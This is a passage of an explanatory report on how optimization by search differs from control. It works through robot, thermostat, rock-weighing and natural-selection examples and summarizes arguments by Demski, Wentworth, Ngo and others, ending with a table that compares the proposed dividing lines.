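Suppose instead that the destination is still room 0, but someone locks the door between rooms 10 and 11. In the table for room 0, the 40 entries for rooms 11 to 50 are now wrong because they send the robot towards the locked door. In the complete table, 2,500 entries are wrong. Correcting only the entry for room 11 would send the robot back to room 12, whose entry would send it to room 11 again. The searching robot needs to cross only one door off its map, and its next search finds the long way round. But if its map is out of date, it walks to the locked door like the others.

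| Robot | Stored information | New destination | Locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for room 0 | 100 entries | Needs a new table | 40 entries wrong |
| Complete table | 10,000 entries | Reads different entries | 2,500 entries wrong |
| Search | 100 doors | Searches for the new room | Corrects one door and searches again |

A controller can adapt immediately to a new goal without searching. The complete table allows this, and so does a formula that needs almost no storage. The robot could subtract the destination's number from its current room's number, and add 100 if the result is negative. It stays put if the answer is 0, goes down if the answer is between 1 and 50, and goes up otherwise. From room 30 with room 40 as the destination, it gets 90 and goes up. This works for every destination without comparing routes.

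A thermostat's dial works the same way. When the room is at 67°F, turning the dial from 70 to 65 immediately switches the heat off. The goal is just a number that the thermostat compares with the room temperature, so changing the goal requires no search.

Psychologists use similar changes to study how people choose. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each sequence leading to a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Swapping the rewards is like changing the robot's destination, and swapping the pictures is like changing its map. Finally, participants chose between the two opening pictures, which they had not seen since the swap.

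Someone who relied only on stored values for the opening pictures would keep the old preference. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that such values take little computation to use but do not change when a reward later in the sequence changes. Researchers have traditionally taken a changed preference as a sign that the person used a model of the sequences to calculate the new values.

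However, *Reward Bases* describes an intermediate method, called the successor representation, that can pass the test with swapped rewards. In the building, the robot would store how much time it expects to spend in each room from each starting point, with less weight on the distant future. These 10,000 numbers do not depend on which room has the reward. When the reward moves, the robot multiplies them by the new rewards to get a value for every room, without searching through routes, and can then move to the neighbouring room with the highest value. The stored numbers do depend on the doors and on how the robot usually moves, so a locked door makes many of them wrong.

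This robot compares two actions at each step, but it did most of the computation for that comparison in advance. Computing in advance is therefore a matter of degree, and it is separate from whether a controller compares actions when it chooses one.

### Applying both reductions to a thermostat

Even if control reduces to search and search reduces to control, the two may not be the same thing. They plausibly would be if the reductions were inverses, meaning that applying one after the other led back to the original process. None of the works discussed so far addresses whether the reductions are inverses, but this report uses the example of a thermostat to argue that they are not.

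The earlier description treats a thermostat set to 70°F as a search in which, at 65°F, "on" scores 5 and "off" scores 0. That search can also be described as a controller of its own progress. Its state is the record of scores so far, which starts empty. It can evaluate "on", evaluate "off", or stop and output the best setting found. It evaluates "on" and records a 5, evaluates "off" and records a 0, then stops and outputs "on".

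| | Original thermostat | After both reductions |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | The room's temperature | The scores so far |
| What it can do | Turn the heater on or off | Evaluate a setting, or stop |
| What its actions change | The room | The record of scores |
| When it finishes | Never | After choosing a setting |

The result is a device that schedules evaluations of heater settings. Unplugging the heater breaks the thermostat's feedback loop, because its actions no longer affect the temperature it senses, but the scheduler's loop still works, because evaluating "on" still adds a 5 to the record.

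A good scheduler would skip evaluating "off", which always scores zero, because doing so has no value of computation. It would then only check whether 70 minus the temperature is positive, which is nearly the same calculation as the thermostat's, although its loop still wouldn't include the room.

The scheduler would behave exactly like the thermostat if someone connected it to the heater and ran it again every minute, but that person would have to restore the loop through the room, which the description as a search left out. At 65°F, a thermostat with a working heater and one with an unplugged heater correspond to the same search, with the same candidates, scores and output, so no second step can recover the original loop from that search.

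One can recover the feedback law by running the search for every temperature, keeping the winning action and discarding the scores. This differs from describing the search as a controller of its own evaluations.

Starting from a search leads to a similar mismatch. The hill climber that looked for the best whole number from 0 to 10 becomes a controller that can step left, step right or halt. At position 3, one can describe this controller as a search over those three moves, which change the score by −9, +7 and 0, so it outputs "right". The climb from 3 to 7 then takes five small searches, one at each position. Each outputs a move, whereas the original search outputs the number 7.

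## Where to draw the line between search and control

Applying both redescriptions to a thermostat produces a different device, so search and control must differ somehow. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski tries several dividing lines and finds problems with each.

### Quality of feedback

Simulated annealing can score any candidate it constructs, while the full result of a missile's flight comes too late to help steer it. One could therefore define search as optimization with perfect feedback and control as optimization with poor feedback.

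Demski finds this somewhat appealing but gives counterexamples on both sides. Demski considers stochastic gradient descent and chess programs firmly search, although neither has exact feedback. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random sample of data at each step, so its feedback contains errors. A chess program usually cannot follow every continuation to the end of the game to calculate exactly how good a move is, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Conversely, a thermostat would be just as much a controller if its thermometer were perfect.

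One could reply that even a perfect thermometer does not show how the room would have responded to the other heater setting. That seems right, but it changes the criterion to whether the process can get feedback on several options, regardless of how accurate that feedback is.

### Effects on later choices

Perhaps a process is control if its choices affect its later choices, and search if they do not. Simulated annealing would then be search, because a candidate gets the same score whatever the program tried before it. Playing chess would be control, because losing the queen on move ten changes how good every later move is and removes many moves.

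Demski sets aside two complications. The first is that a contrived score could depend on the search itself, for example by falling each time the program evaluates a candidate, but he does not think this matters here. The second is local search. A hill climber at position 3 evaluates only positions 2 and 4, so its earlier steps determine what it tries next. Demski replies that every position is still available and the program just evaluates a short list of them. He sees this as a controller inside a search, which makes the search more efficient.

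Demski's counterexample is a gambler playing slot machines. The gambler's pulls do not change later payouts, but he keeps every win and loss. Demski counts this as control, so the criterion fails.

### Offline and online

The gambler's case suggests that search and control differ in whether intermediate results count. Demski compares search to offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control to online algorithms, where each outcome matters as it happens. Engineers can let a neural network perform terribly for millions of training steps if it eventually performs well. They would hesitate to train it on a live website, because training can make it much worse before it improves, and customers would get the bad outputs. An online algorithm also has to cope with conditions that change while it runs.

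The distinction between search and control helps explain some mistakes. Reinforcement learning began as a theory of agents that learn while acting, but researchers now often use it offline to produce a good agent, and the rewards that agent earns during training do not matter. Demski was therefore less surprised when black-box optimization, which needs only a score for each candidate, beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

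In a reply to a commenter, he describes another mistake. A researcher who wants to build a controller may test it in a simulated world and, as a shortcut, give it information about that world directly, intending to replace this with learning later. Others may mistake the program for a search technique and compare it with searches. It does badly in that comparison because its designer made choices that suit control.

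Demski calls this the best definition so far but thinks it misses something. His counterexample is natural selection, which he thinks is obviously search even though it looks more like an online algorithm. He suspects that search and control differ in type, much as a map differs from the territory.

### Internal structure and external role

A process counts as a search only if it internally tries and evaluates options, whereas Demski counts a process as a controller based only on how effectively it acts on its surroundings. On this view, a process such as a chess program can be both.

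But an external definition of control may include too much. One commenter argues that a bottle cap is a controller, since it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside the bottle until it breaks. Demski thinks someone could invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and thermostats high, but he does not provide one. Requiring a sensor would exclude the bottle cap, but a sensor is part of a system's internal structure, so the definition would no longer be purely external.

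One can also examine a search from the outside, as machine learning researchers do when they test a trained network on new data. They are then judging the whole training run as a single attempt to produce something that works. And one can examine a controller from the inside by looking for beliefs, goals and plans. Demski therefore suggests that search and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Most objects suit one analysis better, but a chess program needs both.

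A co-author of Hubinger's paper on learned optimization agrees with this suggestion. Another commenter points out that a network's neurons are not labelled as a world model or a planning algorithm, and that several descriptions of the same neurons may be useful. On this view, one should ask when treating a system as a planner helps predict its behaviour.

The glossary entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, similarly calls optimization a viewpoint we take on a process. We take this viewpoint when we can easily predict the outcome by supposing that something forces the outcome towards a target. For example, someone playing against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win. But the entry then says that an optimization process searches for actions and plans, which is a claim about the process's mechanism.

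The suggestion that search and control are kinds of analysis seems partly right. Anyone can choose to look for a search inside a process, but that choice does not determine what they find. Watt's governor has no internal states for valve openings it does not produce, while the Sokoban network has separate states for competing routes, and this difference exists whichever analysis one prefers.

### A continuum of methods

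In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum from search to pure memory. It starts with brute-force search through a large space of strategies, followed by searches that use rules of thumb. Methods such as binary search and Newton's method come next, because they exploit the structure of a problem but still go through possibilities. Direct solutions by calculus are further along, followed by decision trees and finally look-up tables.

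The earlier function 5x² − 70x + 245 shows how similar an iterative and a non-iterative method can be. From x = 15, Newton's method divides the slope, 80, by the curvature, 10, and moves down by 8, reaching the minimum at 7 in one step. Setting the slope to zero and solving 10x − 70 = 0 takes almost the same arithmetic, but Demski lists Newton's method among the iterative strategies and calculus among the non-iterative ones.

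He questions where the line between search and control would go, and proposes not drawing one. He is worried about trained systems that steer towards a goal their designers did not intend. He argues that a system that searches and one that does not are equally worrying if they are equally effective at steering towards such a goal.

Ngo objected that a category this broad includes every highly competent policy. Demski then restricted it to systems that are not totally myopic, to exclude, for instance, a program that answers questions well without steering the world in any direction. This replaced the distinction between search and control with one between totally myopic systems and all others, and he was not sure how to define "totally myopic".

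Brute-force search and a look-up table clearly work differently, even if they are the ends of a continuum and nobody can say exactly where between them search stops.

### Map and territory

Wentworth proposes a different division in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. Suppose someone has rocks weighing 4, 9, 6 and 7 kilograms and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh an 8-kilogram reference weight. They can search in the territory by using a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far. The 4-kilogram rock becomes the first best, the 9-kilogram rock is too heavy, the 6-kilogram rock replaces the 4-kilogram one, and the 7-kilogram rock replaces the 6-kilogram one.

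Alternatively, one can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there. This is a search in a map. It uses the same algorithm, but afterwards one still has to find the 7-kilogram rock in the pile.

The map is useful because one can make it before knowing the task. The same spreadsheet can later help find the lightest rock, or a group of rocks with a given total weight. It is also easy to sort, and once the masses of 1,000 rocks are in order, finding the best match for a new reference weight takes about ten comparisons, while the balance method takes at least a thousand.

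However, a map introduces sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a mass, or the searcher may pick up the wrong rock at the end. A search in the territory needs only an accurate balance. Wentworth notes that, for the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong.

He argues that this is usually the right way to understand the intuitive difference between search and control, because counterfactual options exist only in models. He puts route planners on the map side and thermostats, missiles and even water flowing downhill on the territory side.

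Demski's own example shows that the distinction between map and territory does not match the one between search and control. Someone with a balance evaluates several rocks, discards the bad ones without harm and keeps one. This has all four of Demski's original features of search, although it takes place in the territory. The map-territory distinction separates two ways of searching for a rock better than it separates search from control.

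One commenter doubts that the distinction is real, arguing that both cases involve the same information, stored either in the rocks themselves or in a spreadsheet, which is also a physical object. Another thinks the difference is a matter of degree. For example, people looking for a place in a city keep switching between the map on their phone and what they see around them.

The first objection is correct about the algorithm, and Wentworth says that one could sometimes get the benefits of a map by sorting the actual rocks. But where the information is stored still matters, because people can copy and rearrange a spreadsheet far more easily than a pile of rocks, and a spreadsheet can contain the wrong mass for a rock.

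Demski draws a related distinction for controllers that contain a search. Such a system can succeed as a search by picking the best option in its model, but fail as a controller because that option doesn't work in the world. A navigation system with an old map can fail in this way.

### Internal search and external optimization

Adam Shimi, who also studies the theory of agency, prefers to separate internal optimization from external optimization. Internal optimization is a search inside a system. External optimization, as in Flint's definition, is behaviour that reliably moves things towards a target. A thermostat optimizes externally without searching internally. Shimi also held that every internal optimizer is an external one.

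Wentworth replied that a search always takes place within a model, perhaps an implicit one, and that if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside it. Suppose a route planner compares routes using a map of the wrong city. It finds the fastest route on the map, but a driver who follows its directions may get no closer to the destination.

Shimi answered that the program still reliably pushes its own memory towards a good solution. Wentworth accepted this but said that the answer moves the boundary of the system. The driver cares about the system that includes the car and the streets, and Wentworth's objection holds for that system.

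If internal search and external behaviour don't always occur together, it matters what we can infer about behaviour from internal search. Hubinger's co-author conjectured that systems that search behave more coherently on unfamiliar inputs. Given a very different input, a search will still look for an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller without a search seems more likely to stop working altogether.

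The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument, because a system might behave coherently across a wide range of inputs without searching. The cleaning robot's subtraction rule supports that doubt, since it works for any destination without comparing routes.

The co-author also wanted to distinguish search from control purely by behaviour, since behaviour causes the damage, but the team had not found a way to do so.

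The conjecture may be more plausible for complicated tasks. The co-author would be surprised if a rocket could choose its own target and evade countermeasures without any search. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, performed well without a search procedure in their design, and the co-author did not know whether they had learned one. Demski agreed that it was very unclear what control can do without search. He asked whether a fairly complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, should count as search.

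### Natural selection

Natural selection is the hardest case for most of these lines. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. A filter used once has a limited effect, but natural selection applies one in every generation to new variants of the survivors. Demski counts it as search because it tests genetic codes by whether the organisms carrying them survive.

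A commenter compared natural selection with Demski's four features of search and found that only one clearly fits, which is direct feedback on each organism. Natural selection cannot construct arbitrary organisms, because new ones are modifications of existing ones. How well an organism does also depends on what evolved before it, since other organisms form much of its environment. And natural selection has no final output, only the organisms alive now.

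Another commenter added that natural selection has no map, cannot go back and can never reach most possible organisms. The commenter thought natural selection had most of the characteristics of control, but acknowledged that it tests many variants in parallel.

Suppose a drought leaves an island with mostly hard seeds, and birds with thick beaks survive more often than birds with thin ones. Both kinds are alive at the same time, so the comparison between them is real, unlike one between the path a missile took and a path it did not take. This is the best reason to call natural selection search. But it also resembles control, because the surviving birds eat the hard seeds and so change which beak will do best in the next generation.

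Natural selection does not fully meet the definition of search, because it keeps many candidates and never finishes. It also does not fully meet the definition of control, because it has no sensor separate from the organisms it affects.

Ngo suggests distinguishing search from control by how a process connects to its environment. To call a process a searcher, one only has to identify what it found at the end, though this may be very complex. To call it a controller, one has to identify both its observations and its actions. The individual actions are usually simple, and if they are complex, the controller needs a search to find them.

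Evolution can be described as either search or control. To a doctor trying to eliminate a virus that keeps mutating, evolution seems to steer the world towards states in which the virus survives. Over longer periods, it is easier to treat organisms as the results of a search and ignore the small steps that produced them. Ngo concludes that evolution searches by iterated control, whereas humans control by iterated search. For instance, a person crossing a city may compare several routes at each stage of the journey.

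Under Ngo's formula, both views are plausible because they describe different levels of the same process. But the formula relies on a loose sense of "control", in which evolution's "actions" are births and deaths that no part of the process chooses. Ngo also had doubts about the word "search", because someone who writes a poem line by line, guided by intuition, does not seem to be searching a space of poems. He suggested "design" as a more neutral word.

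*Optimisation*, an essay from May 2026, avoids the word "control" and separates behaviour shaped by selection from behaviour guided by predictions. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic by selection, while a hacker uses predictions to get into a secure computer. Many cases mix the two, such as humans evolving to be good at lying. "Selection" here refers to how the behaviour arose, so a system that selection produced need not compare options itself.

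According to the essay, systems guided by predictions can pursue their goals in new situations, within the limits of their world models, while selection produces things that generalise poorly. Both this claim and the co-author's conjecture about searchers can be true, although they look like opposites. The essay compares animals and bacteria that selection has shaped with planners that have a world model, whereas the conjecture is about systems that search for good outputs when they act.

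The essay's distinction is also hard to apply. One commenter objects that gradient descent, which the essay lists as selective, has no population and rejects no candidates. Another replies that it effectively selects among all the small steps it could take. Others suggest that prediction often involves selecting between competing hypotheses inside the system. These arguments again raise the question of whether control contains a hidden search.

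### Which loop is outermost

In his February 2026 essay on goal-models, Ngo asks which comes first if search and control can contain each other. A rocket steers towards its target, but somebody has to select the target first. A dancer controls their movements while performing a piece, but had to choose that piece, a style of dance and a career. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and has to select a plan first. These examples suggest that selection is the outer loop and control the inner one.

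Ngo then proposes that the criteria for these selections come from another control process. For example, people think of themselves as successful or good, and they adjust their actions to maintain this identity, choosing goals that fit it and avoiding evidence against it. If so, the outermost loop may be a control process.

One commenter asked where identities come from and what makes some preferable to others. If people choose among possible identities, that choice is another selection outside Ngo's outermost loop. If evolution or culture shaped the identities, the dispute over natural selection comes up again.

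Another commenter doubted that the levels have a strict order. Someone who wants to see their family may decide to go to Chicago and then to book a flight. If the flights are too expensive, they may reconsider the trip, so the lower-level decision can affect the higher one.

Whether search or control is the outer process also varies between systems. One reviewer of Demski's post notes that reinforcement learning, as an outer controller, can produce an agent that selects among options, while a human who selects among designs can build a thermostat.

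In another response to Ngo's essay, a commenter rejects the examples, arguing that the student and the dancer are still engaged in control because each gets only one career. In the commenter's view, where a process falls between selection and control depends on the size of the gap its world model has to bridge. A dancer who chooses a dance in advance must predict their own skill, among other things. A dancer who learns six dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best, is closer to selection because they only have to rely on the coach's taste resembling the judges'.

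A commenter on *Selection vs Control* describes a similar difference in film and video. In the 1990s, studios put great effort into each of a few films and waited months or years for feedback to affect what they made next. YouTube's algorithm uses viewers' responses to select among thousands of finished videos. Studios had to rely much more on predicting what audiences would like than the algorithm does.

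This proposal works well for natural selection. Organisms live or die in the real environment, so the process needs no model to predict how they would do, and the proposal classes it as selection, as Demski does. The proposal is less helpful for a thermostat, which has no world model with which to bridge a gap. It also suggests that a chess program is close to selection even while playing a real game, because it knows the rules exactly, though Demski would still call the game control.

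### Four processes under each line

The table applies these lines to four processes. For the chess program, some lines classify the moves it plays differently from the moves it only examines. The thermostat counts as guided by prediction because the 2026 essay includes things made by a designer who predicts. The first four lines nearly always put the thermostat under control and random sampling under search, and differ mainly in how they classify chess and natural selection.

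| Dividing line | Thermostat | Chess program | Natural selection | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect feedback (search) or poor feedback (control) | Control, unless its thermometer is perfect | Control | Control | Search, if its scores are exact |
| Whether choices change later choices | Control | Control in the game, search when examining moves | Control | Search |
| Offline (search) or online (control) | Control | Control in the game, search when examining moves | Control | Search |
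| Whether it tries and evaluates options internally | Control | Search | Search | Search |
| Map or territory | Territory | Map | Territory | Either, depending on the candidates |
| Internal search or external optimization | External | Both | External, with no clear inside | Internal, and external if its scores are accurate |
| Shaped by selection or guided by prediction | Prediction, by its designer | Prediction | Selection | Selection |
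| Gap for a world model to bridge | Unclear, as it has no model | Small | None | None, if its scores are exact |
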